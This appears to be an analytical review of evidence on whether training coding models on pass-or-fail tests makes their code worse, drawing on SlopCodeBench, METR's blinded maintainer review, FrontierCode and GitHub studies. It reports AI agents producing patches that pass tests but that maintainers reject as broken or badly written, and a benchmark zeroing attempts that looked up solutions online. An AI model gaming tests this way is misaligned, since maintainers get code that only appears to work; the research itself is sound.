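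*Investigating The Smells of LLM Generated Code* compares such models with people. It uses 1,000 Java tasks, half from textbooks and half from the programming forum Stack Overflow. Each task had a reference solution, either written by a textbook author or taken from a highly rated forum answer. Four models released between 2021 and 2023 attempted each task once: Codex, GPT-3.5-turbo (the model behind ChatGPT at the time), Gemini Pro 1.0 and Falcon-7B. Three static analysers counted code smells.

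The models' programs averaged 31.7 smells and the reference solutions 19.4, an increase of 63%. Much of the difference is layout.

| Smells per program | Reference | Falcon | Gemini Pro | ChatGPT | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment and placement | 11.2 | 19.2 | 19.6 | 20.5 | 24.2 |
| Everything else | 8.2 | 8.4 | 11.8 | 11.3 | 11.7 |
| Total | 19.4 | 27.6 | 31.4 | 31.8 | 35.8 |

Nearly all the smells in the first row are indentation errors. A program that consistently indents by an amount the analyser doesn't expect can break the rule on almost every line, and an automatic formatter would fix it in a second. Layout accounts for 79% of the models' excess smells over the reference solutions. Without layout smells, the excess falls from 63% to 31%.

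Even the 31% may be too high. The models' programs averaged about one "unutilized abstraction" each, roughly a class that nothing else uses, and the reference solutions had none. Such a class is to be expected in a stand-alone exercise, so the two sets of programs may just have been packaged differently. Leaving out this smell as well lowers the excess to 19%. The researchers also counted smells per program, not per line, so longer programs would tend to score worse.

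OpenAI released Codex in 2021, before InstructGPT, so Codex probably learned by imitation alone. Its code had the most code smells overall, but excluding layout smells, it was almost equal to ChatGPT's. The two models differed in many ways, but the comparison gives no sign that preference training had produced a high standard of code quality that test rewards could then lower.

The study also shows how average code quality would change if a developer discarded these models' failing programs, as a test reward does at its optimum under the KL formula. It would change little for three of the models. ChatGPT's correct programs averaged 31.3 smells and its incorrect ones 32.9, and the gaps for Codex and Gemini Pro were also small. Falcon's correct programs averaged more smells than its incorrect ones, at 32.1 compared with 23.7, so discarding its failures would raise its average. However, the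 correct and incorrect programs came from different tasks, while a test reward compares attempts at the same task.

These early studies show that test rewards are not the only reason models write poor code, but they don't show whether those rewards later made the code worse.

### How SlopCodeBench measures decay

A single short program gives a model little opportunity to make bad design decisions. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) has agents build a program and then extend it several times. The benchmark has 36 problems divided into 196 stages, called checkpoints. At each checkpoint the agent receives a new specification and the files it wrote earlier, but not its earlier conversation or the tests. The specification describes only the program's external behavior, so the agent has to choose the internal structure.

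In one problem, the agent writes a tool for searching source code. The first version handles only Python files. The second must also handle JavaScript and C++, the third must match code by its structure, the fourth must apply automatic fixes, and the fifth adds Go, Rust and Java. An agent that wrote Python-specific logic throughout the first version will have to rewrite much of it, or work around it.

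Orlanski and colleagues measure quality in two ways. Structural erosion is the share of a program's complexity that sits in overly complex functions. Each function f gets a mass based on its cyclomatic complexity, CC, and its number of lines of code:

```
mass(f) = CC(f) × √lines(f)

erosion = total mass of functions with CC above 10 / total mass of all functions
```

Suppose a program has one function of 100 lines with a complexity of 16, and ten small functions with 9 lines and a complexity of 3 each. The large function has a mass of 16 × √100 = 160, and the small ones have 3 × √9 = 9 each, or 90 in total. Erosion is the large function's share of the total mass, 160/250, or 0.64. If the agent split the large function into four functions with a complexity of about 5 each, erosion would drop to zero.

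The second measure is verbosity:

```
verbosity = lines that are flagged or duplicated / all lines
```

A line is flagged if it matches any of 137 patterns of wasteful code, such as a variable used only once. A line that matches several patterns counts once.

Neither measure covers everything critics mean by quality. The two versions of the second-largest-number function have complexities of 2 and 8, so both would have an erosion of zero, and names don't count at all. The wasteful patterns come partly from agent-written code and complaints on social media, so they may detect agents' bad habits more reliably than people's, though this matters less when comparing one model with another.

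Erosion rose in 77% of the agents' runs and verbosity in 75.5%. The average number of functions with a complexity of at least 10 rose from 3.6 at the first checkpoint to 23.7 at the last. In one of Claude Opus 4.7's programs, the main function grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight checkpoints. By the end, it handled seven command-line options with seven nearly identical pairs of branches, where a single helper function would have been enough.

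The agents' code also scored worse than human programmers' code on both measures. Erosion averaged 0.68 and verbosity 0.44 for the agents, compared with 0.34 and 0.19 across 473 human Python projects. The agents' erosion rose about five times as fast per checkpoint as erosion in the human projects did between sampled commits. This ratio is hard to interpret, because a checkpoint always adds substantial features while a commit may only fix a typo.

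This decay happens while a fixed model extends its own program, so it is not quality drift. An agent's programs could decay in exactly the same way before and after reinforcement learning.

The benchmark offers some evidence on whether test rewards can correct bad structure during long tasks. Orlanski and colleagues correlated each program's erosion with the agent's results at the next checkpoint. The correlation was −0.018 with the pass rate, essentially zero, and 0.167 with cost. Program length predicted both better, at −0.212 and 0.502. So eroded programs were slightly more expensive to extend but hardly less likely to pass. If the same holds during training, even a test reward that covered a whole series of extensions would do little to discourage erosion. These correlations combine different problems and models, though, and a comparison of clean and eroded versions of the same program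 might find a larger effect.

### Successive models on the same problems

The table shows Orlanski and colleagues' results for three series of models, with the oldest model in each series first. Every agent received a plain prompt that asked it only to solve the problem and keep track of its dependencies. "Core tests" check behaviour that the specification states explicitly, and "all tests" includes tests from earlier checkpoints.

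| Model | Erosion | Verbosity | Passes core tests | Passes all tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.2 Codex | 0.73 | 0.50 | 56.1% | 9.7% |
| GPT 5.3 Codex | 0.64 | 0.46 | 60.7% | 11.2% |
| GPT 5.4 | 0.51 | 0.33 | 62.8% | 10.7% |
| GPT 5.5 | 0.49 | 0.32 | 66.8% | 14.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.70 | 0.43 | 57.7% | 9.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.75 | 0.44 | 67.3% | 9.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.76 | 0.48 | 65.8% | 8.2% |
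| Kimi K2.5 | 0.72 | 0.44 | 39.8% | 4.6% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.76 | 0.51 | 51.0% | 10.7% |

OpenAI's models improved on both measures with every release, but GPT 5.5's code was still more eroded and more verbose than that of the average human project. Models from Anthropic and from Moonshot, the Chinese company that makes Kimi, got slightly worse.

The improvement in OpenAI's models is too large to be chance. The declines are less certain. Each model's erosion has a spread of about 0.2 across checkpoints, and checkpoints of the same problem are not independent. If we count each of the 36 problems as one observation, two equally good models could easily differ by 0.05. Using the same problems for every model makes the comparison somewhat more precise, but a rise from 0.70 to 0.76 is still weak evidence of a decline.

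Code quality fell a little in two of the three series and rose a lot in the third. If training on tests generally made code worse, and developers were doing more of it with each release, we would expect quality to fall in all three. The critics could reply that OpenAI found a way to counteract the effect. That is possible, but it would mean that a decline is not an inevitable result of how these companies now train models.

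### Thirteen models from October 2026

Kadam compared newer models, all current in October 2026. Three were closed (Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon) and ten had openly released weights. He measured how often each model solved problems from programming contests held after 1 July 2026, which none of the models could have seen in training, and correlated this solve rate with other measures of the model's code.

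| Property of the code | Correlation with contest pass rate |
|---|---|
| Maintainability issues per 1,000 lines | −0.96 |
| Rating by a language-model judge | 0.90 |
| Security issues per 1,000 lines | −0.97 |
| Programs both correct and secure (BaxBench) | 0.97 |
| Speed, by processor instructions (EvalPerf) | 0.22 |
| Speed, by running time (Mercury) | 0.15 |

The models that solved more problems also wrote more maintainable and more secure code, but not faster code. Models that solved a larger share of longer tasks in software repositories also showed less erosion on SlopCodeBench (a correlation of −0.97).

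Despite the strong correlation, the difference between models can be modest. Among the four models that Kadam studied most closely, Claude Opus 5.5 had 21.4 maintainability issues per 1,000 lines, about a quarter fewer than gpt-oss-120b's 29.2. Padding code with harmless lines also lowers the number of issues per line. Kadam acknowledges that Claude Opus 5.5, which was also the judge, may have overrated its own code.

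The models also fall into three groups, with the closed models solving 67% to 70% of the contest problems, the leading open models 41% to 62%, and the three older open models 22% to 28%. A correlation across such groups mostly reflects the gaps between them, and may be weak evidence of whether a leading company's next release will write cleaner code than its last.

The results from Orlanski and colleagues suggest caution. Across their 15 models, the correlation between erosion and the share of checkpoints where the core tests passed is only about −0.3, calculated from their published table, and it is slightly positive without GPT 5.4 and GPT 5.5. Kadam's models are newer and differ more in ability, which could explain why he found a much closer relationship. But his paper is a single-author preprint, his employer funded it and supplied the human raters, and his correlations are so close to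 1 that they need an independent check.

Even if the pattern is real, it describes differences between models at one moment, not a change from one generation to the next. It would still count against a simple version of the critics' argument, that models get better at passing tests at the expense of readable code. Ordinary tests don't directly reward speed or maintainability, yet only maintainability was better in the stronger models, so something other than the tests must account for at least part of the difference. This could be better training data, separate rewards for quality, or a general ability that helps with structure more than with speed.

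Newer models can write more secure code than their predecessors and still often write insecure code. On SusVibes, a benchmark of tasks from real repositories, each leading model's pass rate was 38 to 44 percentage points higher on the functional tests than on the security tests. A reward based only on the functional tests would have counted every solution that passed them as a success, including the insecure ones.

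### Sonar's evidence on severity

Sonar, which sells code analysis tools, compared models on Java assignments. According to Kadam, it found that a newer model passed more benchmark tests than an older one but its code had more severe bugs. Kadam treats this as industry data and doesn't use it as evidence for or against any technique. Sonar has a commercial interest in the conclusion, since companies that worry about hidden bugs are more likely to buy its tools.

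The share of bugs that are severe can also rise while the number of severe bugs falls. Suppose an older model's programs contain 100 bugs, 10 of them severe, and a newer model's contain 40, 8 of them severe. The severe share has doubled from 10% to 20%, although the newer model has fewer severe and non-severe bugs. A model that learns to avoid easy mistakes first would produce this pattern without getting worse at anything.

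Bug severity is still worth tracking separately, because a pass-or-fail reward removes only the bugs that its tests catch. If those bugs tend to be obvious, the ones that remain after training will be harder to find. A researcher could check this by counting severe bugs per task in each successive model's programs, including only programs that pass the same tests.

### What else changes between models

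None of these comparisons isolates the effect of the test reward, because a new release changes many things. The developer may have altered the model's size, training data, preference training and the reward itself, and usually publishes little about any of them. Some of these changes push quality in opposite directions. Orlanski and colleagues measured a fall in erosion of 0.24 between GPT 5.2 Codex and GPT 5.5. They would have measured the same fall if test rewards had no effect and other changes lowered erosion by 0.24, or if test rewards raised it by 0.10 while better data and quality rewards lowered it by 0.34.

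The largest step in the OpenAI series, from 0.64 to 0.51, coincides with a switch from a Codex model, which OpenAI specialises for coding, to a general one. The general model may have had less training on tests, so its code quality may have suffered less. It is equally plausible that OpenAI had improved its rewards for style. OpenAI says it was already using such rewards for codex-1 in 2025. The published results are consistent with both explanations.

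Instructions also affect code quality. Orlanski and colleagues repeated the benchmark with a prompt that told agents to avoid unnecessary exception handlers, heavy nesting, very large functions and similar faults.

| Model | Erosion, plain prompt | Erosion, quality prompt | Passes all tests, plain → quality prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.3 Codex | 0.64 | 0.42 | 11.2% → 11.2% |
| GPT 5.4 | 0.51 | 0.28 | 10.7% → 9.2% |
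| GPT 5.5 | 0.49 | 0.21 | 14.8% → 9.2% |

The prompt lowered erosion by 0.22 to 0.28, about as much as the whole series of OpenAI releases did. Coding tools include their own instructions, so a company could make its agent's code look much better or worse by changing them, without retraining the model. The results also show that these models could write better-structured code than they did by default. However, the agents' programs still tended to decay as they grew, and GPT 5.5 passed all the tests less often with the quality prompt.

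The coding tools changed along with the models. Orlanski and colleagues generally ran each model in the earliest version of a tool that supported it and could complete the benchmark, so GPT 5.2 Codex ran in version 0.93.0 of OpenAI's Codex program and GPT 5.5 in version 0.124.0. But for models that they ran in several tools, the choice of tool made almost no difference to erosion. Kimi K2.5 scored 0.71 or 0.72 in each of three tools. GLM 5.1 scored 0.71 in one tool and 0.70 in another, even though it passed the core tests twice as often in the first. A change of tool therefore seems unlikely to explain all of the improvement in OpenAI's models, unless it brought new instructions about code quality.

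The comparison also has no control group. All the models in SlopCodeBench date from after reinforcement learning on checkable rewards had become a major stage of training. Differences between them could reflect how much of this training they had or how well it was done, but none of them shows what a current model would write without it. Models from before 2024 can't serve as the control group, because researchers tested them on other tasks, often in Java, and with other measures.

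Running the old models on the new benchmark would be of limited use, because GPT-3.5-turbo would probably fail most of the later checkpoints, and a program that never reaches the difficult features has less opportunity to erode. A fairer comparison would use short tasks that both old and new models can solve, and run the same analyser on the code from Codex, ChatGPT and a current model. This would show whether quality had fallen, but not why.

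Evidence from real projects is even harder to interpret. Kadam cites a study of GitHub projects that adopted the Cursor editor, where analyser warnings and code complexity rose substantially and stayed higher. Orlanski and colleagues found that erosion in 321 established projects was slightly higher after January 2024, with a median increase of 0.014. Both changes could have occurred because programmers accepted more code and reviewed it less carefully, whatever reward the models had been trained on.

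Kimi K2.5 and Composer 2, which Cursor built from it, come closer to a before-and-after comparison, and SlopCodeBench includes both. Erosion was 0.72 for each, and verbosity was 0.44 for Kimi K2.5 and 0.45 for Composer 2, while the share of checkpoints where the core tests passed rose from 39.8% to 52.6%. Cursor's training seems to have made the model better at the tasks without changing the structure of its code. But the two models ran in different tools and with different reasoning settings. The released Kimi K2.5 had also been through Moonshot's own later training, so it may not be the model Cursor started from. Cursor's style rewards may have cancelled out some damage from the test rewards, or neither kind of reward may have affected structure.

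## What maintainers find in code that passes tests

Measures such as erosion and warnings per line don't show whether a project's maintainers would accept the code. Since 2025, researchers have asked maintainers to judge models' patches directly or to write down the standards a patch must meet. The results show how often maintainers would reject code that would earn the full reward for passing tests.

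### METR's blinded review

METR, an organisation that evaluates what AI models can do, published the most careful of these studies in March 2026. The study used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real issues (mostly bug reports) from 12 open-source projects. An agent's patch passes if it satisfies tests taken from the original human fix. The Qwen Team builds training tasks in much the same way, so passing this benchmark is close to earning a pass-or-fail test reward.

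METR recruited four active maintainers, two from the machine-learning library scikit-learn, one from the documentation tool Sphinx and one from the testing tool pytest. Their projects account for 95 of the 500 issues. The maintainers reviewed 296 patches by five models, of which 265 had passed the tests and 31 had failed. METR included the failed patches to see whether good work was failing the tests, and found this on only one of 27 issues.

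The maintainers reviewed each patch on GitHub as they normally would, and either accepted it or requested changes. METR did not tell them whether a person or a model had written it. They couldn't run the project's automatic checks, but they knew the patches had passed a test-based grader. METR also made two choices that favoured the models. It asked the maintainers to ignore missing tests, because it hadn't prompted the agents to write proper ones, and it removed leftover debugging files before the review.

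For comparison, the maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged in the past. They accepted 68% of these.

### How far acceptance fell below the test score

METR treated the 68% as the highest acceptance rate a model could reasonably get from these maintainers, and divided each model's acceptance rate by it. A model whose patches they accepted on 34% of the issues would therefore get an adjusted score of 50%. Patches that failed the tests counted as rejected.

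On average, the adjusted acceptance rate was 24.2 percentage points below the test score, with a standard error of 2.7. Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points. These gaps imply that the models passed the tests on about 58% of the issues and that the maintainers accepted their patches on about 23%, or 33% after the adjustment. So the maintainers accepted about two in five of the AI patches that passed the tests, compared with about two in three of the human ones.

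The human baseline is the least certain part of this calculation. With only 47 patches, the true rate could plausibly be between 55% and 81%, which would put the adjusted gap between about 16 and 30 points. METR's published margins don't include this uncertainty. The maintainers may also have recognised some of the human patches, since the patches came from their own projects. If recognition made them more lenient, the true baseline is lower and the gap is smaller.

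The maintainers rated the human patches on average as 90% of the way to being mergeable, so many of the rejected ones seem to have needed only finishing touches. METR also tried a lower bar, counting a patch as successful if the maintainers rated it more than 80% of the way there. About 85% of the human patches cleared this bar, but the models still scored only about half as well as they did on the tests, so fussiness about small details can't explain most of the gap.

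### Poor quality and broken function

The maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection. Some patches solved the problem but were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. Others did not fix the issue, or fixed it but broke something else. These patches had also passed the tests, so the tests missed incorrect code as well as poor quality.

More thorough tests could catch a patch that breaks another feature, but not a misleading name. The 24-point gap therefore overstates how often patches behave acceptably but contain unacceptable code. But the count of quality rejections leaves out patches that were both broken and badly written, because only the main reason for each rejection was counted.

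### What changed from model to model

Claude 3.7 Sonnet had 51 patches that passed the tests, compared with 30 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The maintainers accepted many more of its patches, but they also found more that passed without properly fixing the issue. Claude 4 Opus had 60 passing patches, but acceptance hardly rose. Many of its patches passed tests that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's had failed, but the maintainers rejected them for poor code quality.

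More complaints about quality can therefore be a sign of progress. Reviewers rarely argue about the style of a patch that doesn't work, so a model that fixes more bugs will also give them more working but untidy code to reject. Someone who counted only quality rejections would have concluded that Claude's code had got worse.

With Claude 4.5 Sonnet, the number of passing patches rose only from 60 to 63, and most of the improvement was in code quality. Like OpenAI's results on SlopCodeBench, this is evidence against the idea that code gets worse with every release.

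Models with almost the same test score can differ a good deal in what reviewers think of their code. GPT-5 had 61 passing patches, about as many as Claude 4 Opus and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, but METR found its code quality substantially weaker than the Anthropic models'. The ranking may have changed, since GPT 5.4 and GPT 5.5 wrote less eroded code than the Claude models on SlopCodeBench.

The study also offers weak evidence that the gap is growing. Adjusted acceptance rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than the test score, with a standard error of 5.5. When METR left out GPT-5, which was not the best model on the benchmark when it came out, the difference fell to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. For scikit-learn, the trend went the other way. Acceptance was still rising, so even a growing gap would not mean that the models were getting worse.

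### Limits of the comparison

METR does not claim that the models cannot write acceptable patches. The agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor usually revises a patch after a reviewer comments on it. The human patches in the baseline were the final merged versions, so they already included any such revisions. Better instructions might also have closed part of the gap.

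The study covers part of one benchmark, and all the agents ran in the same software. Its newest model, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, dates from 2025. Kadam reports that the leading system scored 97% on the benchmark by September 2026, and that OpenAI had stopped using it in February because models had increasingly seen its contents in training. A model that has memorized the accepted fix will tend to write code a maintainer would accept, so the gap on unfamiliar issues could be wider than the one METR measured.

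### A smaller study from 2025

METR had run a simpler version of the comparison in August 2025, using Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The agent worked on 18 issues, 15 from the JavaScript library stdlib and three from the Python testing library Hypothesis. The original developers had needed 1.3 hours per issue on average. The agent's patches passed the developers' tests 38% of the time, plus or minus 19 points. METR's own staff then reviewed 15 patches and judged that none could be merged as they stood.

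Four of these 15 patches had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting or typing problems, and two had other faults such as verbose or brittle code. One didn't implement the main function correctly. The reviewers estimated that the four would take 26 minutes each to fix, about a third of the time the original developers had spent on an average issue.

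Much of this was work the agent had left undone, such as writing documentation, rather than badly written code. The two projects are large and unusually strict. The reviewers knew that a model had written the patches and compared them with the human versions, but there was no check on how strictly they would have judged a human patch. The later study is therefore much better evidence, though the earlier one shows what a narrow reading of "passes the tests" leaves out.

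One of its published examples is a function that cuts a section out of a text without splitting an emoji. The human version handles the positions and returns the result. The agent's version first checks the type of all three arguments, with a separate error message for each. It then counts the breaks between characters, adds one, and checks whether the total is zero, which is impossible. This code, from an early 2025 model, is a small example of the over-defensive style that Cognition and Karpathy complained about.

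### FrontierCode's test of mergeability

Asking maintainers to review every patch is too slow for a benchmark that people want to run on each new model. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, June 2026) presents an alternative from Cognition, in which maintainers write down their standards once and software applies them. More than 20 maintainers wrote 150 tasks for 36 open-source projects, spending over 40 hours on each task. The 100 hardest tasks make up the Main subset, and the 50 hardest make up the Diamond subset.

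Each task has its own list of criteria. Hidden tests check whether the patch works, and the project's own tools check that it builds and follows the formatting rules. Some criteria go further:

- The agent's own tests have to fail on the original, broken code. A test that passes there doesn't detect the problem.
- Limits on the files and the number of lines changed catch patches that alter more than they need to.
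- A language model reads the patch and judges matters such as readability and design.
- Where a good solution might use different function names from the reference, a language model adapts the tests to fit it.

The maintainer marks each criterion as a blocker or a non-blocker. A patch that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise its score is the weighted share of all the criteria that it meets.

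One task shows how a patch can behave perfectly and still score zero. A C++ program prints warnings in many places, and the agent has to move them all to a new function, `LOG_WARNING()`, which adds the prefix "warning:" and prints to the standard error stream. Some warnings run over several lines. In shortened form, the maintainer wants this:

```cpp
LOG_WARNING() << "This removes the identifiers.\n"
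              << "Other tools may reject the file.\n";
```

Claude Opus 4.8 consistently wrote this:

```cpp
LOG_WARNING() << "This removes the identifiers.\n";
std::cerr << "Other tools may reject the file.\n";
```

Both versions print the same text in the same place, because `std::cerr` is the standard error stream, so no test of the program's present behaviour can distinguish them. But if a programmer later changes `LOG_WARNING()` to write to a file, the first line of each warning will go to the file and the rest will still appear on the screen. The model may have switched to `std::cerr` because calling the function again would have printed the prefix twice.

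At launch, Claude Opus 4.8 scored highest, with 51.8% on all 150 tasks, 34.3% on Main and 13.4% on Diamond. GPT-5.5 scored 6.3% on Diamond, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 4.7%. The best open model, Kimi K2.6, scored 37% on all 150 tasks and 3.8% on Diamond.

Low scores like these don't necessarily mean that the models write unreadable code. At the end of June, Cognition posted a score of 53.8% for Claude Sonnet 5 on the full set, with 57.6% of attempts clearing every blocker (reproduced in traeai, 2026). Those attempts must have earned about 93% of the available marks on average. The model therefore lost 42 points to failed blockers and about 4 to everything that the maintainers considered desirable but not essential. Style and readability mostly fall in the second group. Since the blockers include correctness as well as design faults like the one in the logging task, we can't tell from the scores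 how much of the failure was about quality.

Newer models have done better. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* explains that Cognition revised the benchmark after launch to give zero to attempts that looked up a solution on the internet. LLM Reference, a site that collects benchmark results, lists scores on Main in that version of 54.6% for Claude Opus 5.5, which it checked against Cognition's data in October 2026, and 53.4% for Claude Opus 5. The launch score of 34.3% is not strictly comparable, but a rise of 20 points in four months suggests that mergeability is improving quickly. Cognition has since moved its leaderboard to version 2.0.

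Cognition has a commercial interest in the subject. It sells the coding agent Devin, and its *Research* page describes the models it trains for software engineering. It has also trained a model with rewards for quality, so a benchmark on which most models do badly supports the case for its methods. Cognition keeps the tasks private to stop models from learning them, but outsiders therefore can't check whether a blocker reflects a project's real standards or one maintainer's preference. A study like METR's, with human patches graded on the same criteria, would help settle this.

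### Projects that adopted Cursor

Benchmarks use isolated tasks, but *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025), the Cursor study that Kadam cites, examined whole GitHub projects that had started to use the Cursor editor. It identified 806 such projects by a configuration file that Cursor users sometimes add, and took the date of that file as the date of adoption. It matched these with 1,380 projects in the same programming languages that had developed similarly until then but had no such file.

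They compared the two groups with a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose warnings rise by 50% in projects after they adopt Cursor, and by 20% in similar projects over the same months. The method assumes that warnings would also have risen by 20% in the adopting projects without Cursor, and attributes the rest of the rise to adoption. Since 1.5 divided by 1.2 is 1.25, the estimated effect is a 25% increase.

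The adopters added three to five times as many lines of code as expected in the first month, but the increase disappeared after two months. The effects on quality lasted longer, with static-analysis warnings rising by 30% and nesting-weighted complexity by 42%.

Both figures are totals for a whole project, and He and colleagues attribute much of the rise in warnings to the added code. They also modeled how size, speed and quality affect one another from month to month. In that model, adopting Cursor had no significant effect on warnings, but complexity rose by about 9% beyond what the project's growth would predict. The 9% is the better guide to whether the code itself became more complex.

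Even the larger effects depend on the statistical method. He and colleagues report three, and the third one doesn't confirm the main result:

| Change after adopting Cursor | Main method | Older regression method | Separate estimates by month of adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static-analysis warnings | +30% | +18% | −10% (not significant) |
| Complexity | +42% | +26% | −4% (not significant) |
| Share of duplicated lines | +7% (not significant) | +2% (not significant) | 0% (not significant) |

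The third method estimates the effect separately for the projects that adopted Cursor in each month, then averages the results. Many of these groups had fewer than 100 projects, so the method could easily miss a real effect. It also adjusts only for what the projects were like before adoption, while the other two take account of later changes. He and colleagues prefer their main method but say they can't fully resolve the disagreement, and they advise caution about the findings on quality.

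The effects were larger in projects where the people who edited the Cursor file had also made at least 80% of the commits. This makes it more likely that using Cursor caused the rise, though part of the effect could still come from less careful review. Projects in the comparison group may have used other AI tools, so the study measures the effect of adding Cursor to whatever people were already doing.

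### Warnings in AI-authored commits

Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, collected 302,579 commits from 6,299 GitHub projects. Each commit's record named one of five assistants (GitHub Copilot, Claude, Cursor, Gemini or Devin) as author or co-author. The researchers ran static analysers on the files before and after each commit. They counted a warning as introduced if it was new and pointed to a line that the commit had changed.

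The study found 484,366 introduced issues, of which 89% were code smells, 6% were likely errors and 5% were security problems. Only 9.1% of the commits introduced any, so these averaged about 17 each. A minority of large or careless changes seems to account for most of the issues.

The most common issue was an overly broad exception handler, with 41,374 cases. It made up 15% of the issues in Python code. In one example, Claude Code added a handler to the web-archiving program ArchiveBox that caught and ignored every error while loading a file. The project removed the handler within hours. The high count supports critics who say that such handlers are common in AI-written code, but Liu and colleagues did not compare AI-written code with human-written code. They explain that people often use AI without recording it, so they had no reliable way to find commits written by people alone.

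The same commits also removed 439,817 code smells, slightly more than the 432,748 they introduced. The difference is too small to mean much either way, and the comparison slightly favours the assistants, because a smell counts as removed if it disappears for any reason, including when a commit deletes the code around it. For likely errors and security problems, the assistants introduced more than they fixed, with about 1.5 security problems introduced for each one fixed.

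Of the issues that Liu and colleagues could track, 22.7% remained in the latest version of the project. The proportion was almost the same for issues more than nine months old as for those under three months old, so most fixes seem to have come early. The researchers checked about 100 issues by hand and judged 86% to be real. Some of the rest may be false alarms that a maintainer would ignore.

Across the assistants, the share of commits that introduced an issue ranged from 7.5% for Copilot to 14.8% for Gemini. Devin introduced the fewest issues per commit, at 0.89, and Claude the most, at 1.95. People may give these tools different kinds of work, which could explain some of the differences.

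### Why a gap is not a decline

In these studies, some patches passed the SWE-bench Verified tests even though maintainers would have sent them back for poor code quality alone. This supports the claim that quality goes unrewarded when tests are the only reward.

These studies do not show that training made the code worse, though two raise the possibility without testing it. METR wrote in 2025 that models trained on automatically checkable rewards might be expected to do better on tasks that a computer can check than on those it can't. He et al. suggest that models write overcomplicated code "perhaps because training objectives prioritize passing tests" over readability. The projects in the Cursor study could use models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and the researchers did not know which model wrote what or how its developer had trained it.

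Maintainers would reject some patches that pass the tests even if reinforcement learning had no effect on style. A model trained only by imitation would sometimes break a project's conventions, and so would a skilled programmer new to the project. SlopCodeBench's comparison with human projects also can't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because it compares models with people rather than with their own earlier versions.

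Blinded review like METR's could also supply the missing comparison between a reference model and the same model after test-only training, but it would take a lot of reviewing. Suppose maintainers accepted 40% of the reference model's passing patches. To reliably detect a fall to 30%, they would need to review roughly 350 passing patches from each model. METR's four maintainers reviewed fewer than that in total. Using the same issues for both models would reduce the number needed somewhat.
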